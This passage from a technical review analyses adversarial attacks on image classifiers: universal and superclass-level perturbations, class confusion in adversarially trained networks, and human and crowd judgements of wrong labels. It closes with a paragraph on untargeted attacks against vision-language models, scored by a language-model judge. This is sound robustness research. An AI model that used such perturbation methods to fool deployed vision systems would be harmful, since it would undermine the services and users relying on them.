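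That test is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the strict link between share and size to simplify the argument. Random noise also explores only the surroundings of real photographs, so the test would miss a large region in some other direction. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. When they computed the perturbation from images of a single class, it still fooled nearly as many images across all classes, but the dominant label changed with the class they had used. Region size can't explain that change, because the size of a region in a fixed network doesn't depend on which images the attacker picks.

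Ye and colleagues built targeted universal perturbations, each designed to make VGG-16 assign every image to one chosen class. The perturbations succeeded on 73% to 84% of the images for ten arbitrary classes, and on 94% for brain coral. Brain coral is easier to reach than the others, but an attacker can make many classes dominate.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose that the perturbation overwhelms the photograph. When they gave VGG-16 the perturbation alone, its ranking of the classes almost matched its average ranking for perturbed photographs. In the first few layers, the network's response to a perturbed photograph was closer to its response to the original photograph, but in the deeper layers it was much closer to its response to the perturbation alone. Ye and colleagues found that all nine of their networks gave the perturbation alone the same label they most often gave perturbed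 images. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) had already described images as behaving like noise to universal perturbations, and *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reaches a similar view from targeted ones.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Adding v to an image x changes the score of class k to

$$z_k(x+v) = z_k(x) + w_k^{\top}v$$

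The last term doesn't contain x, so a universal perturbation adds a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the image. Suppose a basenji picture scores 12 for basenji, 10 for Ibizan hound and −2 for brain coral, and the perturbation adds 0, 1 and 16 to these scores. The new scores are 12, 11 and 14, so the label becomes "brain coral" even though Ibizan hound was the runner-up. A truck picture with similar gaps between its scores would also become "brain coral". An attack tailored to the basenji picture could instead close the 2-point gap to Ibizan hound, but that would do little to change the truck's label.

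Deep networks are not linear, so the bonus varies somewhat from image to image, and the photograph still has some influence. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) repeated the graph experiment on the smaller VOC2012 dataset and found dominant labels, but also strong links between classes of the same category, such as cats and dogs. In Mopuri and colleagues' dog test, universal attacks likewise caused some dogs to be classified as other kinds of dog.

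### Networks trained on adversarial images

Adversarial training is the standard defence against these attacks. Each training step attacks the current network and trains it to label the altered images correctly. The resulting network, often called a robust model, resists small perturbations better but still misclassifies many images. Its remaining mistakes show which classes an attack can still reach once training has removed the easier errors.

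*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) charted these mistakes as confusion matrices for six datasets, including ImageNet. Each matrix has a row for every true class and a column for every predicted class. All six were roughly symmetrical, so if attacks often made a model label class A as class B, they also tended to make it label B as A. The classes in such pairs were usually alike in shape or belonged to the same superclass. On STL-10, which has ten classes, attacks almost never made a model label a dog as a truck.

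For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of less than 2/255. They report the same symmetry, but not what share of the mistakes stayed inside a superclass. The most robust ImageNet class was 78 percentage points more accurate under attack than the least robust one. An ordinarily trained network already had a 68-point gap between classes on unaltered images, so most of the inequality may have little to do with attacks.

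Cats are the most vulnerable class in CIFAR-10. A robust model mislabelled 290 of 1,000 cat images before the attack and 738 after it, but the kinds of mistakes hardly changed. Other animals accounted for 86% of the wrong labels before the attack and 87% after it, compared with 56% if the nine wrong classes were equally likely. Dog labels alone rose from 30% to 34% of the mistakes. The attack seems mostly to have produced more of the mistakes that the model was already prone to. But it was a version of PGD that rescales the model's scores before computing the loss, which can concentrate the attack on the runner-up class, so other attacks might have changed the mix of wrong labels more.

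For some of those images, the attack could reach only one wrong class. Tian and colleagues took 200 cat images that an attack had made the model classify as dogs, then retrained the model without dog images. The attack now failed on 119 of them and moved the other 81 to a different wrong class.

The background also affects the new label. When Tian and colleagues gave all the cats a white background, the model labelled 403 of them correctly under attack, up from 262, and labelled 136 as dogs, down from 254. Without an attack, the same change raised the number of correct labels only from 710 to 742. They also gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, and under attack the robust model confused the digits that shared a background. Two classes that an attack often confuses may therefore have only their surroundings in common.

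Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, looked for the same grouping inside the networks. They removed a network's nonlinear parts, which left one weight vector for each class, and computed the cosine between every pair of vectors. In a robust CIFAR-10 model, the cosines were close to 1 for two animal classes or two vehicle classes and close to −1 for an animal and a vehicle. An ordinarily trained model did not show this clear grouping. The grouping also appeared in ten classes from a reduced version of ImageNet. This grouping alone doesn't predict where an attack will go, because similar weights can make a class either easier or harder to reach.

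Recent research still relies heavily on small datasets. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) trains networks with a penalty based on their confusion matrix under attack to protect the weakest classes. It tests the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests versions of CLIP on the full ImageNet, using models that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial images. CLIP compares pictures with text, so it can also choose among superclasses, such as "car" or "bag", without retraining. Dong and colleagues attacked the models one level above the 1,000 classes, with a loss that rewards pushing an image out of its superclass. They found the models much less robust there than their training was meant to make them. They attribute this to the training attacks,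 which use only the 1,000 original labels and so teach the network little about the boundaries between superclasses.

The images made at the superclass level also fooled the models on the original 1,000 classes, and more often at larger budgets. This suggests that even if attacks on a robust model mostly stay among related classes, that isn't evidence that more distant classes are out of reach. The results don't show which classes an ordinary untargeted attack reaches, because the superclass attacks used a different loss.

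## Attacks designed to leave the true class's superclass

An attack that changes a model's label from "basenji" to "Ibizan hound" doesn't show whether the same perturbation budget could have reached "tow truck". To find out, researchers have to change the attack's goal so that only labels outside the true class's superclass count as success.

### Definition

Let f be the classifier, y the correct class of the source image x, and S(y) the set of classes in y's superclass. Kumano and colleagues call an altered image x′ a superclass adversarial example if

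$$f(x') \notin S(y) \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,x') \le \varepsilon$$

where d is the distance between the images. If every class is its own superclass, this is the ordinary definition of an untargeted success.

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues had already proposed almost the same definition in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), under the name "hierarchical adversarial examples". They also require the model to label the source image correctly, and they let superclasses overlap.

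There are two ways to use this definition. A researcher can rescore an ordinary attack, by taking the images it produced and counting how many left the superclass. Or the researcher can redesign the attack, so that it searches for a label outside the superclass. The two counts can differ because, for any single image,

$$\min_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x') \in S(y)\right) \;\le\; \mathbb{1}\left(f(x'_{a}) \in S(y)\right)$$

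where x′ₐ is the image that a particular attack produced. The left side is 1 only if no image within the budget leaves the superclass. The right side is also 1 if such images exist but the attack didn't find one. Superclass accuracy under any real attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness, and a redesigned attack usually gives a lower and more accurate limit.

### Trying every class outside the superclass

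Ma and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10's classes into six animals and four vehicles, and used CIFAR-100's standard 20 superclasses of five classes each. They first ran ordinary untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 and examined the images the models misclassified.

On CIFAR-10, 76% to 80% of the wrong labels were in the right superclass, depending on how the model had been trained, compared with 47% for wrong labels chosen at random. On CIFAR-100, the share was 37% to 39%, compared with 4% by chance. Most mistakes on CIFAR-100 therefore left the superclass, though far fewer than the 96% expected by chance. Later in the paper, Ma and colleagues report a share of about 25% for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network, and they don't explain the difference.

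These shares were close to those for mistakes on unaltered images. Ma and colleagues conclude that images altered by untargeted PGD are no more effective at changing the predicted superclass than unaltered ones, but this holds only among misclassified images. The attack causes many more misclassifications, and it lowered the superclass accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-100 network from 82.6% to 24.9%.

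The redesigned attack by Ma and colleagues tries the classes outside the true class's superclass one at a time (95 classes for a CIFAR-100 image). For each class, it runs targeted PGD from a random point within the budget and stops if the model predicts that class. It fails only if it has tried every class without success. Ma and colleagues call this a "worst-case" attack, meaning the worst case for the model, though it is closer to what Carlini and Wagner call the "best case".

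The table gives superclass accuracy at a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its output for an altered image differs from its output for the original.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Untargeted PGD | Every outside class tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 98.9% | 79.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 97.5% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
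| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 95.7% | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 82.6% | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 69.8% | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 67.7% | 41.3% | 28.8% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is the clearest case. Untargeted PGD changed the label of every image, but about four in five of the new labels were still in the correct superclass, animal or vehicle. With the same budget, the redesigned attack moved every image into the wrong superclass. For this network, the budget therefore doesn't explain why untargeted PGD usually produced nearby labels.

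Adversarial training makes it harder to move images between superclasses. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the redesigned attack failed on 72% of the CIFAR-10 images, while untargeted PGD left only 48% with the correct class. Bai and colleagues also found that, on a robust network, the rates at which attacks moved CIFAR-10 images between some vehicle and animal classes were almost zero. But an attack that can choose among all the outside classes needs only one of them to work, and the redesigned attack still moved about a quarter of the images.

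### A network built for the hierarchy

Ma and colleagues also propose a defence, HAR, which uses one network to predict the superclass and a separate network for each superclass to predict the class within it. HAR multiplies the two probabilities, so if the first network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the dog network gives "basenji" 0.8, the final probability of "basenji" is 0.72. Each network goes through adversarial training separately, so the superclass network learns only to distinguish superclasses.

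On CIFAR-10, HAR raised superclass accuracy under the redesigned attack from 72.0% to 79.5% with adversarial training, and from 79.8% to 81.2% with TRADES. On a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100, the gains were over ten points.

The evidence for HAR's design comes from the smaller datasets. On the full CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.4 and 0.1 points against the strongest version of the attack. Ma and colleagues call the 0.4-point gain significant, but they tested only 1,000 images, so it amounts to four images. HAR also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points, and its 21 small networks together had about four times as many parameters as the single network they were compared with.

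### One loss for the whole superclass

Trying every class outside the true class's superclass is slow on ImageNet, which has nearly a thousand of them. Kumano and colleagues look for faster methods. One keeps the separate targeted attacks but runs them in order of score, highest first, and can stop after the first few.

The other method runs a single attack with a loss that covers the whole superclass. Take again the basenji picture that scores 12 for basenji, 10 for Ibizan hound and 8 for tow truck, and suppose that the two dogs form a superclass. Instead of pushing the image toward the hound, a superclass margin attack measures the dogs' lead over the truck, since the truck is the best class outside. Kumano and colleagues try three ways of combining the scores inside the superclass:

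- The max version uses only the highest score, which here is the basenji's 12.
- The sum version adds up the scores, or the probabilities, or each score multiplied by its probability.
- The LogSumExp version takes log(e¹² + e¹⁰), about 12.1, so the basenji gets 88% of the weight and the hound 12%.

The max version can alternate between the two classes, because lowering the basenji's score may raise the hound's, and vice versa.

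Adding up the cross-entropy losses of the classes in the superclass works very badly. After 100 steps it left an ordinary ImageNet network with 50.3% superclass accuracy, while an attack that ignores superclasses left it far lower. Kumano and colleagues explain that lowering one class's probability raises the others'. For a superclass of n classes, the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the score of class i is n·p_i − 1, where p_i is that class's probability. With two classes, if the basenji has a probability of 0.9 and the hound 0.05, the gradients are +0.8 and −0.9. The attack therefore raises the basenji's score and lowers the hound's, which makes the network more certain of the correct answer.

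### Results on ImageNet

Kumano and colleagues attacked two networks of the same design, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial images. They used 5,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 8/255 and up to 100 steps of PGD. The figures below show superclass accuracy for the loss that worked best on each network, except in the last row, where they tried only cross-entropy.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
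|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary untargeted | 12.2% | 26.1% |
| Single superclass loss | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| Targeted, up to three outside classes | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Targeted, every outside class | 0.0% | 20.6% |

One step with the LogSumExp margin loss cut the ordinary network's superclass accuracy to 7.0%, lower than the best untargeted attack reached in 100 steps.

On the adversarially trained network, trying the highest-ranked classes first saves a lot of computing time. With cross-entropy, targeting only the highest-ranked class outside the superclass left 27.5% of the images in their superclass, and targeting the top five left 21.9%. Trying all the remaining classes lowered that by only 1.3 percentage points and took about 25 hours, compared with nine minutes for the top five. This fits the theory that highly ranked classes are usually the easiest to reach, and shows that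 it also holds when the attack has to skip the other classes in the true class's superclass.

The single superclass loss took about two minutes, the same as the ordinary attack, and came within 1.1 points of the full search. How the classes were combined made little difference to the strongest results. When each score was multiplied by its probability, the max, sum and LogSumExp versions gave 21.9%, 21.7% and 21.8%, a difference of about ten images between the best and the worst.

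### Why the ordinary attack left so many superclasses

Kumano and colleagues say that ordinary attacks typically cause confusion within a superclass. Their results contradict their stronger claim that these attacks "cannot cause superclass misclassification" when the groups follow visual similarity. The untargeted attack cut the ordinary network's superclass accuracy from 81.7% to 12.2%, so it moved about 85% of the images that had started in the right superclass into a wrong one.

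The small size of the superclasses explains much of this. Kumano and colleagues divide the 1,000 classes into 558 superclasses, with an average of 1.79 classes each and a standard deviation of 1.57. At least 116 superclasses must contain a single class, and for those any wrong label counts as leaving the superclass. A randomly chosen class shares its superclass with only about 2.2 other classes on average.

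The figures also imply that the 120 dog breeds are spread across at least nine groups, because even eight equal groups of 15 would put the standard deviation above 1.57. An attack that turns a basenji into a distant breed of dog can therefore count as leaving the superclass here, while it would count as staying inside Canine in the figures of Ozbulak and colleagues. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that the small groups helped the ordinary attacks on ImageNet.

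Kumano and colleagues stopped every attack, including the ordinary ones, only when the label left the superclass. Suppose an untargeted attack changes the basenji's label to Ibizan hound, which is in the same superclass, at step 3, and to whippet, which is outside it, at step 40. The attack continues after step 3 and counts as a success at step 40. The 12.2% is the share of images whose label never left the superclass in 100 steps, which is a much stricter test than whether the first wrong label is in the superclass.

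The large budget also made it easier for images to leave their superclass. Several superclass attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% in only ten steps. On the adversarially trained network, however, many images stayed in their superclass under every attack.

The choice of loss has a smaller effect. The most successful of four untargeted losses left 12.2% of the images in the right superclass, and the other three left between 14.4% and 20.7%.

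Given these details, the numbers are consistent with the weaker claim that wrong labels tend to be close relatives of the true class, since a close relative often belongs to a different one of the 558 groups. They don't establish that claim, because the paper doesn't report how many first wrong labels fell inside the superclass. The 26.1% for the adversarially trained network doesn't provide that count, because it includes images the network still classified correctly.

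The small superclasses also limit what we can conclude from the 0%. Kumano and colleagues motivate their work with a car that mistakes a Persian cat for a speed limit sign, but their single-loss attacks move an image toward the highest-scoring class outside its superclass. With superclasses this small, that class could easily be another animal. Showing that attacks can move images to less related classes requires a test with much broader superclasses.

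### Eleven broad groups

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, provide such a test. They use WordNet to divide the 1,000 classes into 11 groups:

| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 130 |
| Other mammals | 88 |
| Birds | 59 |
| Reptiles, fish and amphibians | 60 |
| Invertebrates | 61 |
| Food, plants and fungi | 63 |
| Devices | 172 |
| Structures and furnishing | 90 |
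| Clothes and coverings | 92 |
| Implements, containers and miscellaneous objects | 117 |
| Vehicles | 68 |

A random wrong label would stay in the same group about 10% of the time.

FilterFool makes an image look as though someone had applied an ordinary photo filter, such as one that sharpens detail or brightens dark areas. A small neural network learns the changes, using a loss with two parts. The first keeps the result close to the real filter's output. The second adds up all the positive scores in the image's own group and subtracts the highest score outside it. For a dog image, lowering this second part reduces the positive scores of all the dog classes and raises the score of the top class that isn't a dog.

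Shamsabadi and colleagues used 3,000 validation images to compare FilterFool with earlier attacks. The table shows how often each attack changed ResNet-50's label and how often the new label was in a different group. BIM is an iterative attack much like PGD.

| Attack | Label changed | Group changed |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 40.5% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| SparseFool (alters few pixels) | 99.0% | 39.0% |
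| ColorFool (alters colours) | 91.7% | 40.0% |
| EdgeFool (enhances detail) | 98.1% | 37.4% |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 100% | 96.9% |
| FilterFool (nonlinear detail filter) | 100% | 100% |

Five untargeted attacks that work in different ways all left about 60% of images in the right group, compared with 10% for wrong labels chosen at random. Of 390 dog images, BIM changed the predicted label of 336 (86%) to another kind of dog, and DeepFool did so for 352 (90%). These shares are close to the rate for canine images in the transfer experiments, even though these attacks ran directly on the network and had no random target.

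When the new label was in a different group, the change was often small. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute much of the attacks' success at changing the group to confusion between devices and containers, which WordNet separates by function.

FilterFool moved every image to another group, but its changes are much larger than BIM's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss. Two other results isolate it better. The aimed version of BIM uses no information about groups, but it moved 96.9% of images to another group because the least likely class, which it aims for, is usually unrelated to the true one. Shamsabadi and colleagues also built a version of FilterFool with the same filters but an ordinary untargeted loss. With the nonlinear detail filter, the correct class stayed in ResNet-50's top five for 81.4% of the images under the ordinary loss and 2.6% under the group loss.

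The advantage shrinks when the images are tested on another network. FilterFool images made on ResNet-50 changed ResNet-18's label in 40.7% of cases and its group in 22.1%. So in nearly half of the successful transfers, ResNet-18's new label was still in the original group, though the attack had pushed every image out of its group on ResNet-50. SemanticAdv, which shifts an image's colours at random and uses no groups, changed the group on ResNet-18 more often, in 27.4% of cases.

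### The size of the change needed

Another way to test a superclass boundary is to train a classifier on superclasses. The robustness library's *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* shows how to use WordNet to combine ImageNet classes into broader ones and treat the result as a new dataset. Any successful untargeted attack on a classifier trained on that dataset changes the superclass. The drawback is that this tests a different network from the one with 1,000 classes.

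In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) attacked a two-stage classifier. The first stage sorts images from 393 ImageNet classes into eight groups (fish, birds, reptiles, clothes, food, vehicles, electrical devices and dogs), and a separate network for each group then picks the class. They adapted PGD and DeepFool to attack either stage, and both attacks fooled the first stage on all 1,000 test images.

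The changes were still very small. DeepFool had to change an image by an average of 0.45% of its L2 norm to switch the group, and by 0.20% to switch the class within a group. Leaving the group took a little over twice as large a change, but this ratio is only a rough guide, because the two stages are separate networks and the attack on the second stage also had to leave the group unchanged.

The predicted group can also change because the image contains more than one object. In an example from Heidarizadeh and colleagues, their attack changed the prediction from "vehicle" to "clothes" by shifting the network's focus from a car to the person inside it.

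### What rescoring misses

For Kumano and colleagues' adversarially trained network, rescoring the ordinary attack gives a superclass accuracy of 26.1%, while their faster targeted attack gives 21.5%. Rescoring overstates the network's superclass robustness by 4.6 points (about 230 of the 5,000 images) compared with the faster attack, and by 5.5 points compared with the full search. Extra attempts explain little of the difference, because attacking with the single superclass loss gives 21.7% with one run per image.

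Larger groups lead to larger errors. On CIFAR-100, where every superclass has five classes, the same comparison gives 43.1% and 26.1%, a gap of 17 points. With Shamsabadi and colleagues' 11 groups, aiming BIM at the least likely class on ResNet-50 leaves 3.1% of images in their original group, whereas rescoring BIM would suggest that 59.5% can't be moved to another group.

Rescoring can rank two networks in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network on ordinary untargeted attacks and another on attacks aimed at classes outside the true class's superclass. The second network had higher superclass accuracy than the first under untargeted PGD (40.8% against 37.0%), but lower accuracy under the attack that tries every outside class (21.0% against 24.0%).

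A test on CIFAR-10 gave a far bigger reversal. Ma and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises a network for giving probability to the wrong superclass. This raised superclass accuracy under untargeted PGD from 84.1% to 87.4%, so a researcher who only rescored the ordinary attack would have picked the network with the extra term. Under the redesigned attack, that network scored only 22.3%, against 77.4% for the network without the term.

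*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) derives broader labels from WordNet, removes those that are too general, and defines the attack's goal as moving the model's prediction outside the true class's broader label.

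## Ordinary model errors and human judgements of wrong labels

When an attack makes a classifier label a basenji as another breed, the attack may not be the reason the new label is a dog, because classifiers also mix up dog breeds on ordinary photographs. Ma and colleagues found that, on the small CIFAR images, mistakes stayed inside the superclass about as often under untargeted PGD as on unaltered images. The large ImageNet counts don't include this comparison because Ozbulak and colleagues left out every image that any of their models misclassified.

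### Ordinary mistakes by superclass

Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022) supply part of the missing comparison in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, which studies errors on unaltered images. They used WordNet to sort 253 ImageNet classes into ten superclasses, which range in size from 6 kinds of boat to 116 breeds of dog. A ResNet-18 trained to choose among the ten superclasses was right on 96.5% of 12,650 test images, while another trained to choose among the 253 classes was right on 71.2%. Wen and colleagues conclude that most mistakes stay inside a superclass.

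The two figures come from separate networks, so the conclusion is indirect. The 253-class network picks the wrong class on 28.8% of images. If it picks the wrong superclass as often as the ten-class network does, on 3.5% of images, then about 12% of its mistakes are outside the correct superclass and 88% are within it. The accuracies listed for the separate superclasses average 95.7% when weighted by test images, not 96.5%, which would lower the 88% to 85%. A wrong class chosen at random would be in the correct superclass about 27% of the time, mostly because nearly half of the 253 classes are dogs.

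The table applies the same estimate to each superclass.

| Superclass | Classes | Wrong class | Wrong superclass | Mistakes that stay inside (estimate) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 116 | 36.4% | 2.3% | 94% | 46% |
| Bird | 52 | 17.0% | 3.2% | 81% | 20% |
| Insect | 27 | 26.4% | 4.4% | 83% | 10% |
| Monkey | 13 | 34.9% | 6.0% | 83% | 5% |
| Car | 10 | 32.4% | 12.4% | 62% | 4% |
| Cat | 8 | 20.3% | 7.5% | 63% | 3% |
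| Fruit | 7 | 21.7% | 8.3% | 62% | 2% |
| Fungus | 7 | 15.7% | 6.0% | 62% | 2% |
| Truck | 7 | 30.3% | 21.1% | 30% | 2% |
| Boat | 6 | 9.0% | 5.0% | 44% | 2% |

Trucks have the lowest estimate because the ten-class network labelled 17.7% of the truck images as cars. If cars and trucks formed one superclass, the estimate for trucks would rise from 30% to 89%, even though the network would make the same mistakes.

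These estimates are as high as the rates for attacked images, or higher. In the transfer experiments, 84.6% of canine cases stayed among canines, 71.4% of bird cases among birds and 42.1% of boat cases among boats. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a network with only these 253 classes can't label a dog as a tennis ball or a sofa, so the estimates are probably too high for the full ImageNet. Still, they don't suggest that attacked images stay within their own category more often than images the network misclassifies without an attack.

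The high rate for dogs is therefore partly due to the label set. Even without an attack, the 253-class network got more than a third of the dog images wrong. Wen and colleagues gave their system the correct superclass in advance and used a specialist network for each one. Accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 75.1%, so most of the difficulty was in choosing among similar classes within a superclass.

### When the "mistake" is right

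Some labels that ImageNet counts as wrong are reasonable answers. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters looked at classifiers' apparent mistakes alongside the official labels and example images of the classes, and accepted a significant share of the classifiers' answers.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the mistakes of one large vision transformer by hand. Peychev and colleagues checked their sorting program against this expert panel, and the program agreed with the panel on 73.1% of the mistakes that both could explain. The network had made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation images for which earlier reviewers had approved extra labels. The five panel members threw out 298 of them (44%), because the network's answer was correct or debatable or because the official label was faulty. One of the 676 was a yellow car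 that the network had labelled a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same model of car with the same style of licence plate.

That left 378 real mistakes. The panel classed 64.0% of them as fine-grained, meaning that the network confused two similar classes. In another 14.3%, the image showed something that isn't on ImageNet's list and the network chose a similar class, as when it called a chinchilla a hamster. So nearly four in five of these mistakes were between similar things, even without an attack.

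The panel also rated the severity of the mistakes and judged 40.7% to be major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. Only 21.7% of the mistakes were not close, so at least 19% of all the mistakes were both close and major. A superclass score would count these as minor.

WordNet distance matched the panel's categories only loosely. The panel called 80.9% of confusions fine-grained when the two classes had the same parent in WordNet, and still 54.3% when their closest shared ancestor was three levels up. It also judged a confusion between "goblet" and "vase" to be fine-grained, although they are four levels from a shared ancestor.

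### Asking crowd workers about attacked images

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, asked people about both ordinary mistakes and adversarial images. They showed each misclassified image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether the class the network had predicted was relevant to the image. They counted the prediction as correct if at least four workers said yes. They used only workers with a record of good work, and they answered more than 500 of the questions themselves to check that a four-fifths majority almost never approved a wrong label.

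The adversarial images came from an untargeted attack on ResNet-101, which altered each image in up to ten small steps. The original images belonged to 20 classes, and the network had classified all of them correctly. Some workers saw the whole adversarial image, while others saw only the eight regions that had contributed most to the prediction according to LIME, an explanation method.

| Network and images | Standard error | Error after workers' answers | Wrong labels accepted |
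|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 31.39% | 17.93% | 43% |
| DenseNet-121, unaltered | 25.53% | 14.37% | 44% |
| DenseNet-161, unaltered | 22.85% | 10.87% | 52% |
| ResNet-101, unaltered | 22.69% | 9.47% | 58% |
| ResNet-101, attacked, whole image | 92.04% | 76.78% | 22% |
| ResNet-101, attacked, key regions only | 92.04% | 70.68% | 31% |

Stock and Cisse report that workers agreed with 22.01% of the predictions on adversarial images, but the error fell by only 15.26 points, which is 16.6% of 92.04. The 22.01% fits if it is a share of the 69.35 points of error that the attack added. The corrected figure of 76.78% in the last column therefore still counts all the network's ordinary mistakes as wrong, even though workers accepted 58% of such mistakes in the first experiment. If they had accepted the same share here, the corrected error would have been about 64%.

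Stock and Cisse conclude that standard tests underestimate how robust networks are, since workers accepted 22% of the wrong labels that the attack produced. But workers accepted 58% of the same network's wrong labels on unaltered images, so they found the attack's labels much less acceptable than the network's usual mistakes.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of images. Ordinary mistakes are common in cluttered pictures, where several labels could be right, while the attack started from pictures the network had classified correctly. The adversarial images also came from only 20 classes.

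The workers' question measures something different from closeness in a hierarchy. A picture of an airliner also shows a wing, so "wing" is a relevant label even though a wing is not a kind of aircraft. In one adversarial example, the network relabelled a jeep as an ambulance because the attack had shifted its attention to a red cross in the picture. Conversely, "Ibizan hound" is wrong for a basenji, even if the breeds are closely related. A worker who doesn't know the breeds might accept it. Vasudevan and colleagues avoided crowd workers because non-experts struggle with such cases.

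Showing workers only the key regions of an image raised their acceptance of wrong labels from 22% to 31%, which Stock and Cisse see as a way to soften the effect of attacks on users. But some of this increase came from hiding the rest of the image. In their examples, a few isolated regions made "torch" or "honeycomb" look plausible to workers, though most people who saw the whole image had rejected the label. Seeing only these regions can make a wrong label easier to understand, but the label is no more correct.

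### Judging labels from an unknown list

Commercial image services aren't limited to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and outsiders may not know which labels they use. If one labels a basenji "dog", its answer doesn't match the ImageNet label, but people wouldn't call it a mistake. In *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022) use this example to argue that an adversarial image should count as a success only if the new label is unrelated in meaning to the true one.

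They tested the idea on Google Cloud Vision with 400 ImageNet-style images. They made adversarial versions with three attacks, each aimed at a randomly assigned class and computed on four ImageNet networks together, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacks used different losses, namely cross-entropy, a combination called Po+Trip, and Logit, which raises the target class's score. They then uploaded every version to two of Google's services, object localisation, which finds individual objects, and label detection, which describes the whole image. Each service returns up to ten labels.

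One person compared the labels with the true class. An image counted as an untargeted success if none of its top ten labels belonged to the same broader category as the true class. The same person also judged the unaltered images, so the attacks' net effect can be calculated by subtraction.

| Images | Localisation: no related label | Net effect | Label detection: no related label | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
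| Unaltered | 31.5% | – | 9.75% | – |
| Cross-entropy | 53.0% | 21.5 points | 34.0% | 24.25 points |
| Po+Trip | 51.75% | 20.25 points | 22.5% | 12.75 points |
| Logit | 62.5% | 31.0 points | 35.0% | 25.25 points |

Logit, the strongest attack, had a 62.5% success rate on object localisation, but about half of the images counted as successes (126 of 250) would have been counted without any attack. Localisation returned only 2.6 labels per unaltered image, compared with almost ten for label detection, so it had fewer chances to include a related label.

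Zhao and colleagues conclude that localisation is much easier to mislead than label detection. The net effects are closer than the raw rates. With Logit they are 31 points for localisation and 25 for label detection, and with cross-entropy the effect is larger for label detection. However, fewer localisation results were correct before the attack. Assuming that no attack accidentally restored a related label, Logit removed every related label from 45% of the images that had one under localisation, and from 28% under label detection. This supports their conclusion, but only when the results on unaltered images are taken into account.

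The attacks also reduced the variety of labels. Localisation returned 161 different labels for the unaltered images but only 83 after the Logit attack, although the attack's targets covered 310 classes. Animal labels became more common. In label detection, "art", "painting", "plant" and "grass" appeared more often, which the researchers compare to universal perturbations pushing images into "brain coral". The new labels may therefore partly describe the perturbation's texture.

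All these judgements came from one person, and Zhao and colleagues call for more annotators and a test of how well they agree. The perturbations were also targeted. Even with Logit, a label related to the chosen target appeared for only 19.25% of images in localisation and 6.25% in label detection, so most of the successful attacks missed their target and produced some other unrelated label. An attack with no target might stop at a class closer to the original and succeed less often on this test.

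### Which content matters

One of the study's examples shows why two judges might disagree about whether an attack succeeded. After an attack on a picture labelled "espresso", label detection returned "tableware", "dishware" and "serviceware". A judge who thinks the picture is mainly of coffee would count the attack as a success, while one who thinks it is mainly of the cup would accept the labels as correct.

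The other picture shows a bell cote, a small structure that holds a church's bells. The labels after the attack were unrelated to bells or towers, but they fit the sky behind the bell cote. Here too, whether the attack counts as a success depends on what the viewer wanted to know.

A user's purpose can also make the test stricter. Zhao and colleagues imagine someone who shares photographs taken in their bedroom and doesn't want software to detect that they show the inside of a home. An attack that changes "bedroom" to "living room" doesn't help this person. The same change would be a real error for a furniture shop that sorts its catalogue by room, but a fixed hierarchy gives both users the same score.

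### Language models as judges

Vision-language models describe a picture in sentences, so their outputs have no single label to compare. Researchers who attack these models often use another language model to compare the descriptions, which avoids the kind of manual work that took 27 hours in the Google study.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested untargeted attacks on four open models with ImageNet pictures. The attack changes each picture so that the model's vision component represents it as differently as possible from the original. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, then compared the descriptions from before and after the attack to check whether their main idea, object or action differed. By this test, the attacks succeeded on at least 93% of images for every model, even at the smallest limit on pixel changes, 5% of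 the pixel range.

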